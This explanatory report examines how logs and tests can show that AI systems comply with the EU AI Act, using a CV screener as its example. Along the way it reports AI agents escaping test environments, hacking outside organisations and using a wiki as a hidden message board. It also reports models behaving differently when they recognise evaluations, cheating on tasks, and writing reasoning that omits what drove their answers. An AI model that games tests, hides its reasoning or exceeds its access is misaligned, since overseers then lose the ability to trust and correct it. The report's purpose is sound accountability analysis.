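Suppose the provider updates the model in September, and only 100 of the 300 sampled rejections come from the new version. The overall bound of 1% still holds for the year's rejections, but it no longer reliably predicts future ones. The 100 clean cases from the new version support a bound of only about 3% for that version. If the provider updates the model every month and the assessor samples 25 rejections from each version, the bound for any one version is about 11%.

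The provider could argue that an update was too small to matter, but it would need evidence, such as the result of running the same applications through both versions. The old reviews are still good evidence about the new version if the scores are nearly identical, but not if thousands of applicants would move across the cut-off.

The result is also weaker if the logs don't represent all the ways the system is used. If only two employers, with 9,000 of the 36,000 rejections, share their logs and the assessor draws all 300 CVs from them, a clean sample supports a bound of 1% for those 9,000 applicants. It provides no bound for the other 27,000, who may have applied for different kinds of job in different languages. Similarly, a sample from an employer's warehouse hiring provides no bound for nursing applicants if the employer later uses the screener to hire nurses.

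A sample of the log can't include events that are missing from it. If the system fails to log rejections when its server is overloaded, even a random sample will miss any errors in those rejections.

### What do records from use add to tests?

A test can show how the screener handles difficult CVs that few real applicants would send. Records from use show what the provider did not think to test, such as unfamiliar qualifications, an employer's odd choice of cut-off, or recruiters who never overrule a score. They can also show whether a system behaves differently when nobody is testing it, as Volkswagen's cars did.

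AI models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of AI models being evaluated from 333 records of models in real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the scores show that models can recognise tests, but not that they normally think about whether something is a test or act on it.

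The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers a single task.

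*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. A model may therefore fail a test because it has misunderstood what the tester wants.

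*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Anthropic looks for this effect inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company's reviewers found signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, that the model had recognised a test and that this had shaped a choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. This is a good objection because an assessor can't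 correct a test score without knowing the direction of the error.

These results strongly support comparing how a system does in tests with how it does in use. OpenAI's models did worse in tests than in use, so a provider can't assume that test scores overstate how well a system will do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly combines fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

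A CV screener that sees one document at a time has fewer clues that it is being tested than an agent working through a long task, but invented CVs might still look artificial. Suppose reviewers find errors in 3 of 300 test decisions and in 12 of 300 logged decisions. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in fifty. The screener may be behaving differently under test, or the real applicants may be harder to judge.

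The provider can separate these explanations by rerunning the 300 logged applications in its test setup, using the same version and settings. If the scores change by more than the normal random variation, something about the test affects the system's behaviour. If they stay the same, the difference probably comes from the applicants.

Runtime logs can't replace tests, because they cover only situations that have arisen. If a log shows no successful attacks, the screener may be secure, or nobody may have attacked it yet.

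### What can a log show about each requirement?

The table applies this to the CV screener and assumes the log is genuine. The middle column includes comparisons with other records, as well as labels and human review. For instance, Buscemi and colleagues list operating logs alongside version histories and records of where training data came from. An assessor needs the last two to connect a score with the data behind the model.

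| Article | What the log can show alone | What it can show with labels, review or other records | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | Whether a known type of error recurs | Whether a safeguard has reduced wrongful rejections | Whether the provider has considered every serious risk |
| 10: Data and data governance | Missing or unreadable inputs during use | Whether real applicants resemble those in the training data | Whether the provider collected the training data properly |
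| 11: Technical documentation | Which version was running | Whether that version behaves as the documentation describes | Whether the documentation is complete |
| 12: Record-keeping | That the system records certain events | Whether expected events are missing | What happened in events that left no record anywhere |
| 13: Transparency and instructions | Which settings the employer used | Whether the employer followed the instructions | Whether recruiters understood the instructions |
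| 14: Human oversight | When someone confirmed or overruled a score | Whether that person had the authority and time to intervene | Whether they really thought about the decision |
| 15: Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Crashes, and different scores for identical CVs | The error rate, within a margin | Resistance to attacks that nobody has tried |

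## How can an outsider trust a log kept by the company it describes?

All of this depends on the log being genuine. An assessor usually has to get the log from the provider or the employer, and both may prefer that the assessor find no problems. To rely on the log, the assessor needs to know that it has four properties, any of which it could have without the others.

| Property | How a CV-screening log could lack it |
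|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the entries | Someone changes "human_review: none" to a recruiter's name |
| No entry is missing | Forty rejections never reach the log |
| Each entry was true when written | The system runs a cheaper model but still writes "4.2.1" |
| The source is known | Nobody can tell whether an entry came from the live system or a test copy |

Engineers have good methods for detecting alterations and identifying the source. Missing and false entries are much harder to deal with.

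### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing one character produces a completely different digest. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest.

In a hash chain, the system calculates each digest from the new entry and the digest before it:

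h(*i*) = H(h(*i* − 1), entry *i*)

H is the hash function, and h(*i*) is the digest after entry *i*. Three entries from the CV screener might give this chain, with invented digests much shorter than real ones:

```
h(0) = 0000   (agreed starting value)
h(1) = H(0000, "cv_88212  0.63  human_review none") = 7c1e
h(2) = H(7c1e, "cv_88213  0.41  human_review none") = a94b
h(3) = H(a94b, "cv_88214  0.58  human_review none") = 30d7
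```

If the employer later changes "none" in the second entry to "recruiter_118" to make it look as if somebody checked the rejection, anyone who recalculates the chain will get e2f0 instead of a94b and know that something has changed. Deleting the entry can also be detected, because 7c1e and the third entry do not produce 30d7.

But an employer that holds the whole chain can recalculate the digests as well:

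```
h(2) = H(7c1e, "cv_88213  0.41  human_review recruiter_118") = e2f0
h(3) = H(e2f0, "cv_88214  0.58  human_review none")          = 5b86
```

The new chain is perfectly consistent, and a computer can rebuild one with a million entries in seconds.

To rule this out, the employer has to give the latest digest to somebody it doesn't control. If a notified body received 30d7 on the evening of 14 March, a rebuilt chain that ends in 5b86 will not match. The employer would need a false entry that leads to 30d7, and it has no practical way to find one. The notified body stores only the digest and doesn't need to see any CVs.

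A digest protects the log only after it leaves the company. An employer that sends one out every evening can still rewrite that day's entries until then. It could also keep two chains and send their digests to different people, who would discover this only by comparing what they received. Publishing the digests where everyone sees the same list makes this harder. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a logging system for AI agents that publishes its digests on a blockchain.

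### What other methods add

| Method | How it works | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle tree | Combines digests in pairs until only one is left | Proof that an entry belongs to the log, without showing the other entries |
| Digital signature | The signer uses a secret key, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key | The source, and proof that nobody has changed the entry since |
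| Trusted timestamp | An outside service signs the digest together with the time | Proof that the entry existed by then |
| Hardware attestation | A chip signs a digest of the software that the computer has loaded | Evidence of which software was running |

With a Merkle tree, an assessor needs only 17 digests to confirm that a particular entry belongs to a log of 100,000 entries.

A signature identifies the source of a log only if the assessor knows whose key made it. A forger can sign a false log with a new key and supply the matching public key with it, so the assessor should get the public key from somewhere else.

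Outside timestamps limit the damage if someone steals a key. The thief can put any date in an entry but can't change when an outside log received it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) therefore uses the outside log's clock to decide whether an entry came before or after the owner cancelled the key.

Hardware attestation could expose a provider that secretly swaps in a cheaper model, as long as the chip's measurement covers the model file.

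### Storing the record before giving the answer

None of these methods protects an entry that is lost before the system stores it. A system is faster if it answers first and writes the log a moment later. If the server crashes in between, the applicant receives a rejection that the employer has no record of.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) presents a prototype that makes this choice explicit. The prototype checks each request to an AI system against a written rule and allows or blocks the request. In the strict modes, it writes a record of the decision, waits for the computer to confirm that the record is in storage, and only then returns the decision with a signed receipt. In the fast mode, it doesn't wait, and it marks the receipt as not durable.

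Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro with four worker threads:

| Mode | Requests per second | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check without a record | 1.7 million | 0.001 ms |
| Signed record, no wait for storage | 27,193 | 0.14 ms |
| Signed record, confirmed in storage | About 242 | 16 ms |

Adding workers did not raise the strict rate, because the prototype stores records one at a time to keep them in order. At that rate, recording a year's 52,000 applications to one employer would take less than four minutes in total, so the provider of a CV screener has little excuse for skipping the wait. A chatbot service with thousands of requests per second would need many recorders or a weaker guarantee.

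The paper also withdraws claims from Beshane's previous article on the system. That article described zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computer did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, but the proof component turned out to be a dummy and Beshane has removed it. The article also gave performance figures that the released prototype did not reproduce. The new version does not claim to prove that a model ran correctly or that a system conforms to the law. An assessor who sees similar claims in a sales brochure should ask for a working demonstration.

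If the rejected applicant had received a receipt with her rejection email and kept it, she could use it to ask the employer for the matching record. After the retention period, though, the employer could answer that it had lawfully deleted the record. The prototype also does not stop an operator from bypassing it, restoring an older copy of the log, or leaving out decisions not yet sealed into a signed batch.

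### Linking AI sessions to what they produced

A software company may log every session with its AI coding agents and still not know which sessions produced a particular version of its product. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed record, Agentic Process Evidence, to link a version to the sessions that produced it.

Suppose three sessions contributed to a change in the CV screener's code. When a developer saves the finished change (a "commit"), a program that the agents cannot access calculates a digest of each session log. It then writes and signs a statement that lists the three digests, the commit's identifier, the software and models used, and the accountable owner.

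Before release, a separate check verifies the signature, confirms that the statement refers to this commit, and recalculates the digests. If the statement is missing or a log has changed, the release stops. If the company later learns that one of its tools was compromised, it can trace the changes made with that tool.

This could strengthen the development records in the technical documentation, but the paper presents only a design and reports no results from operating it. The authors' employer, JFrog, sells the kind of registry in which the design stores its logs and statements, so it would benefit if customers or regulators began to demand such evidence. The authors acknowledge the main limitation, that the program can include only sessions that reach it. If a developer ran a fourth session on a private laptop, the statement could omit it and still have a valid signature.

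### What no signature can cure

A signature shows that the holder of a key vouched for a log entry, but the entry may be false or incomplete.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the software that runs AI coding agents and records what they do. They gave one such program a hash chain and made it falsify its own record while it ran. In 14 runs the program left out the AI model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after the program wrote them.

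Records can also be incomplete without anyone being dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running AI agents, rejected some of the model's replies, such as those requesting several actions at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the resulting records looked complete. AI agents' own transcripts can contain false entries, according to an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR that Kainan and Hershman cite.

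Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each. The AI model that best distinguished altered records from clean ones detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean records. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

Numbering the entries helps a little. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the Commission's Futurium discussion site by the maker of an open receipt tool, recommends sequence numbers and a marker after the final entry. If a record contains entries 0 and 2, the reader can see that entry 1 is missing. But an action that never received a number leaves no gap. The post also argues that the AI Act in effect requires records that a stranger can verify, a claim that goes well beyond the wording of Article 12.

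Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures, hash chains and lodged digests can't show whether entries were left out of a log. Suppose a company says that a person approved every email its AI agent sent to outsiders, and the log shows two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log, signatures and lodged digests would be the same in either case, so by the same reasoning as in Janssen's criterion, nobody can use them alone to confirm the company's claim.

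A claim that every email was approved is easier to refute than to prove. One genuine record of an email refutes it if a complete list of approvals contains none for that email. A provider's own log is therefore better evidence of a failure than of the absence of failures.

The provider may also keep a complete log but show the assessor only the favourable entries. If it hands over ten, a Merkle tree can prove that each belongs to the log, but not that the rest are as favourable. Figuera describes the same problem with outside logs, whose operators can return ten receipts when twenty exist. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly does not try to guarantee completeness.

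### Does a model's written reasoning show what drove its answer?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. A provider may log this text, called the chain of thought, to explain a decision. Even if nobody has altered the text, it may leave out what led the model to its answer.

Researchers have often tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what led to its answer by adding a hint to the question. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on the hint less than 20% of the time. Models can also correct their errors without saying so. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 but then uses the correct value, 13, so some of the work that led to the answer evidently happened outside the written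 reasoning.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, ran a test closer to office work. They asked 15 publicly downloadable models about contested questions and supplied material, such as emails or personal notes, that revealed the user's views. When an answer followed those views, they checked whether the model's reasoning recorded the decision to do so.

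All 15 models recorded it less often when the material came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw documents than when they received a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. A CV-screening agent that opens CVs and recruiters' notes with tools would get much of its information under these two conditions, through tools and from raw documents.

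*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites more favourable evidence, from Emmons and colleagues among others, which suggests that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. This evidence may not apply to CV screening, since a current model can probably score a CV without writing out any reasoning first.

The newest models are making these logs harder for an outsider to trust. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what three leading developers had published by mid-October. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well its GPT-6 Astra can be monitored through its reasoning, and said the model can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remained readable. Anthropic's tests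 still find unfaithful reasoning, but the trend is improving in its more powerful models. None of the three publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

An assessor can still use logged reasoning to decide what to test. If a career gap appears in it, that is a good reason to investigate. The gap may also have affected the decision when the only logged reason is "too little warehouse experience", so the assessor still needs to test for it then.

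### How can an assessor get a second account?

Each of these remedies gives the assessor something to compare with the provider's own account:

| Remedy | What it is good at finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent capture | Omitted and invented entries | Actions that bypass the second recorder |
| Reconciliation with outside records | Missing or surplus entries | Events that neither record covers |
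| Random retrieval | Gaps and selective disclosure | Rare gaps, and false details in entries that exist |
| Unannounced checks | False entries, and special behaviour during audits | Problems in cases that the assessor did not try |

Dai and colleagues placed a second recorder outside the agent software to capture its messages to and from the AI model, the programs it started, and the files it changed. They then checked this record and the software's own log against each other. Using rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the framework.

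A company that controls both recorders can falsify both records, so it matters who holds the second one. The AI model's supplier may also have copies of calls made to the model. Dai and colleagues retrieved a supplier's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the second record exactly. A CV-screening provider that buys its language model could agree with the supplier in advance to let assessors see such copies.

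Figuera would instead have every outside service an agent contacts sign a receipt for the request. The agent's operator could not forge a receipt without the service's key. But services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

Reconciling the log with a record kept by someone else is usually easier, because that record already exists. Comparing the number of applications with the number of scores is a good start, but a provider that lost 5,000 scores could invent 5,000 others to make the totals match. The assessor should therefore check that every application has a score and that every score belongs to a real application. The employer's list of applications isn't entirely neutral, since the employer may also be liable for discrimination. Applicants' confirmation emails are harder for either company to change.

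A mismatch between a company's log and another record does not prove wrongdoing. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, a mail server shows four emails with attachments sent from an agent's account, but the agent's log shows three. A person using the same account may have sent the fourth.

In random retrieval, the assessor picks applications at random from the employer's list and asks the provider for their log entries at once. If 5,000 of 52,000 scores are missing from the log, 30 picks have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, the assessor needs about 300 picks for the same chance. The provider should lodge its latest digest before it learns which applications the assessor has picked, so that it can't write the missing entries on request.

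An assessor can test whether a log's entries are true by creating an event, keeping its own record of it and comparing that record with the log. For example, an authority could send an invented CV through an employer's ordinary application page without warning and ask for the log entry a month later. It would know when it applied, what the CV contained and what answer it received. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation already lets authorities inspect without notice and obtain samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them use both powers remotely.

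Unannounced audits matter because PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel before announced ones, and a provider could just as easily turn on fuller logging only for the week of an audit.

Even a combination of these checks won't give certainty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. Auditors rely less on the company's own statements at each higher level, and could rule out significant deception only at the highest. According to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible.

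### Cost, privacy and security

The computing overhead is mostly small. A service needs about 0.45 milliseconds of processing to create one of Figuera's receipts, which takes up less than half a kilobyte, so 52,000 receipts would fill about 24 megabytes. Dai and colleagues' second record had to be at least 1.08 times as large as the records it checked, and the version they stored was 2.78 times as large.

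Staff time is likely to cost more, because someone has to run the second recorder and investigate every mismatch. For a small CV-screening provider, a daily digest and occasional random retrieval seem proportionate. Continuous independent capture makes more sense for agents that send money or messages by themselves.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because applicants' data can also leak from the second record. Zhao recommends limiting that record to the fields needed for the check and restricting access and retention. Figuera encrypts the receipts, but outsiders can still see which service signed each one.

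Digests can also reveal information. If an entry contains only a score from 0.00 to 1.00, anyone can calculate the digests of all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. Adding a long, secret random number to each entry prevents this.

Deleting old personal data can make a hash chain impossible to verify, because nobody can recalculate a digest from an entry that is gone. Engineers can avoid this by calculating a separate digest of each entry and putting that in the chain. The employer can then delete the entry, keep its digest and still verify the rest of the chain. It can show that an entry existed, but an applicant who complains after the deletion can't find out what was in it.

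Companies have a stronger security objection when an assessor asks for a model's raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman accept that competitors could use it to train their own models, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They would therefore give access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. Several developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR under agreed terms. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An ordinary log of CV scores contains much less that a competitor could use, so the provider of a CV screener can't rely much on this objection.

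## Does the answer change for general-purpose AI models?

Many recruitment tools send each CV to a large language model that another company trained and runs. The tool's provider can log what it sent and what came back, but only the model's supplier can record what happened in between. The AI Act calls such models general-purpose AI models, because they can do many kinds of tasks and other companies build them into their own products.

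General-purpose AI models do not go through conformity assessment, so they carry no CE marking and no notified body examines them. Article 12 does not apply to them either, because it covers high-risk AI systems, and a model becomes part of a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. Logs of a model's use therefore can't be conformity evidence in the strict sense. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on these models, can still use them as evidence.

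### What applies instead

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Annex XI lists what the documentation must cover: the model's design and size, how the provider trained and tested it, the data, the computing power and the energy use. The AI Office sees this documentation only if it asks. Providers must also give companies that build on the model a shorter set of information, which should help them understand what the model can and can't do. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

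Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is that powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

| | High-risk system, such as a CV screener | General-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE marking | Yes | No | No |
| Check before release | Internal control or a notified body | None | The provider's own evaluation |
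| Duty to log use | Yes | No | No express duty |
| Serious incidents | Provider reports them | No reporting duty | Provider reports them |
| Usual supervisor | National authority | AI Office | AI Office |

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Their Annex XI file must include the evaluation results, but Annex XI does not expressly require a record from actual use.

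### Which records does the Code of Practice ask for?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into more specific commitments. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. The chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk.

Signatories send the AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time they release it. The report explains why they consider the risks acceptable and gives the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples are test logs, but five are too few to detect some problems reliably. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, there would be a 59% chance that five random samples contained no cheating. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 50 that chance falls to about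 0.5%.

Independent external evaluators must normally test the model too. A signatory can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable because the field is small, but the AI Office should ask what terms the signatory offered evaluators. After release, signatories give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards.

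Runtime logs can be used to monitor a model after release. The Code lists monitoring methods that signatories must take into account, such as user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs, and checks on reasoning that users can't see. Logging is only an example, so a company can choose other methods. Signatories that run their own products on the model must also monitor it in those products.

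Incident reports are harder to write without logs. A first report is due within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. It should set out the chain of events, and an analysis of the cause should cover the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. Signatories keep the incident information they gather for at least five years, and their evaluation records for at least ten years after release.

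Those periods are much longer than the six-month minimum for a CV screener's logs, but the five-year period covers only material that someone has linked to an incident. The Code sets no minimum for ordinary logs. A company that deletes them after 30 days may have nothing left to analyse when an outsider reports an attack from two months earlier.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's requirement that signatories allocate four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An evaluation score is more credible if the person who checks it does not also decide whether to release the model.

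### Why is there no presumption of conformity?

A company that follows the Code can rely on it to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55, but the AI Office does not have to presume compliance. Only a harmonised standard would give a presumption of conformity. The preamble to the European Union's 2026 regulation describes the codes as having "limited legal effect". The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a binding act.

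Signing the Code still has practical value. The Commission must take a company's commitments under it into account when it sets a fine, and a company that hasn't signed has to show that its own methods are adequate.

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, almost three and a half years passed between its request and the first citation of a standard. At that speed, a standard requested in January 2027 would be cited in mid-2030.

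### What can the AI Office demand?

The duties for new models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 it can request the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. This power is broad enough to include runtime logs, if the company still has them.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model if it lacks sufficient information or wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through the model's interface or other technical means. Detailed rules on access and on choosing the experts took effect on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, summarises them in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an evaluation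 by sending the Commission an alert, which needs only a simple majority of the panel, according to the institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can order the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that a company can also be fined for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to the model.

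The AI Office began on 24 August with a "simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

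### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

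Other incidents came to light through outsiders. On 11 September researchers published an account of an attack that OpenAI agents had made in May on RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI had confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Cornelißen notes that the company filed an incident report about the wiki but the Commission would not say when, although OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. The Act requires prompt reporting, and the AI Office can judge promptness only if it learns when the company first noticed the incident. The company's internal alerts and messages would show that better than the report.

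The European Commission records that its scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and how well people can monitor models. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises them: the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed. In late November the Commission was still gathering information.

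A company can't show from its own logs that it has counted every incident. The AI Office should therefore compare companies' answers with the access records of the organisations their agents reached, because the companies don't control those records.

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in the press argue that this excludes the incidents in which agents escaped from tests. If they are right, the AI Office may be unable to demand the logs of those tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that the company never released. It is weaker for a model already on sale, or for a test version of a model that the company later sells, because the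 Commission's July 2025 guidelines say that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run.

### A hiring tool built on another company's model

Suppose the provider of the CV screener rents its language model from a supplier. The provider is responsible for the high-risk system, including the conformity assessment, even though it has never seen the model's training data. After a rejection, at least three companies may hold part of the record:

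| Record | Usual holder | Duty to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's decision in the personnel software | Employer | None under the AI Act's logging rules |
| Score, cut-off and screener version | Provider or employer | At least six months |
| Text sent to the model and its reply | Provider, and perhaps the supplier | At least six months if the screener logs them, none for the supplier's copy |
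| Exact model version, filters and hidden reasoning | Supplier | None, unless the contract requires it |
| Evaluations of the model | Supplier | Ten years under the Code, if systemic risk |

The provider's written agreement with its supplier under Article 25(4) is meant to close the gaps. The article originally covered suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The European Union's 2026 regulation added "AI model", so a model supplier can no longer argue that the rule is about somebody else. The Act does not say what the agreement must contain about logs. For the CV screener, the agreement should secure at least these things:

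- Each reply from the model comes with the exact model version and a request number, and the screener logs both.
- The supplier gives notice before it changes the model, early enough for the provider to rerun its tests.
- The supplier discloses known weaknesses in tasks like reading CVs.
- The supplier states how long it keeps its own records and can stop deletion when an applicant complains.
- Assessors and authorities can get the supplier's help, under confidentiality if necessary.

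The supplier may not want to keep applicants' CVs, and data protection law gives it good reason not to. It could keep only the request number, the model version and a digest of the exchange, calculated with a secret random number. That would be enough to check the provider's copy of the exchange.

A small recruitment company has little bargaining power with a supplier many times its size. The possible fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking Article 25(4) gives it some leverage, and so does the new AI Office reporting channel that Mätzler mentions for companies that build on models. If the supplier still refuses to identify its model versions, the company should probably choose another model.

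Alternatively, the provider can download an open model and run it on its own servers. The provider then holds all the logs and decides when to update the model. The exemption for open-source components in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models, so a written agreement still seems to be required. It is hard to see how that would work when anyone can download the model without contacting its developer.

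An employer can also become a provider unintentionally. If Example Logistics tells an ordinary office chatbot to rank its applicants, it has changed the chatbot's purpose and takes on a provider's duties under Article 25. The chatbot's maker must then provide documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Many makers will surely include such a ban. An employer that ignores it would have a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

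### When the model changes behind the interface

Suppose the supplier replaces its model one night in June 2028 and keeps the same name for it. The next morning the screener writes this invented entry:

```
time              2028-06-13 08:15:40 UTC
screener_version  4.2.1
model_requested   supplier-large
model_served      not returned
request_id        req_7f31
score             0.47
```

Every field in the log entry is correct, but the entry looks the same as it would have before the supplier changed the model. The supplier didn't tell the AI system's manufacturer about the change, whereas in the PIP breast implant case the manufacturer itself hid a change of gel from its assessor.

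The provider can look for such changes by scoring the same 500 stored CVs every night. Language models often vary a little from run to run, so perhaps five of the 500 normally cross the cut-off in either direction. If 39 cross it on 13 June, something has changed. Even 15 would be strong evidence of a change, since that many would cross by chance on fewer than one night in a thousand. With only 50 stored CVs, the same shift would raise the expected number from 0.5 to 1.5, which is too small an increase to notice.

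This test shows that the scores have changed, but not whether they are now worse for people with career gaps. The provider has to repeat its original fairness and accuracy tests to find that out. Until then, it should go back to the old model version if the contract allows, or have recruiters decide without the scores.

The change may also be a substantial modification that requires a new assessment. The definition does not specify who must make the change, so a provider could need a new assessment for an update it did not know about. The provider could argue that the supplier has become the screener's provider, because Article 25 gives that role to a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system. The supplier would reply that it changed only its own model, not the screener. This reply seems closer to what lawmakers intended, but the wording is open to dispute. Advance notice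 and the option to stay on the old version would avoid most such disputes.

### When the AI Office supervises the system too

The AI Office supervises the model in this example, while a national authority supervises the screener and the employer. An official investigating a bad score may need records from parties under both supervisors. If the model's supplier sold its own CV screener instead, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the screener.

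Article 75, as rewritten by the European Union's 2026 regulation, gives the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of AI systems. The first is systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The second is systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, whoever developed the model. A tool inside LinkedIn that ranks candidates would probably fall into the second group, since the Commission designated LinkedIn as a very large online platform in 2023.

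For systems built on a provider's own model, the exceptions cover regulated products (such as lifts), critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and banks. National authorities also continue to oversee employers and other deployers outside the provider's group.

For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises, copy records and order a company to retain data. A retention order can stop a company from deleting logs after a complaint, but Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for such orders for models. If an official suspects that a model caused an incident, the company's routine deletion may remove the logs before a request for information arrives.

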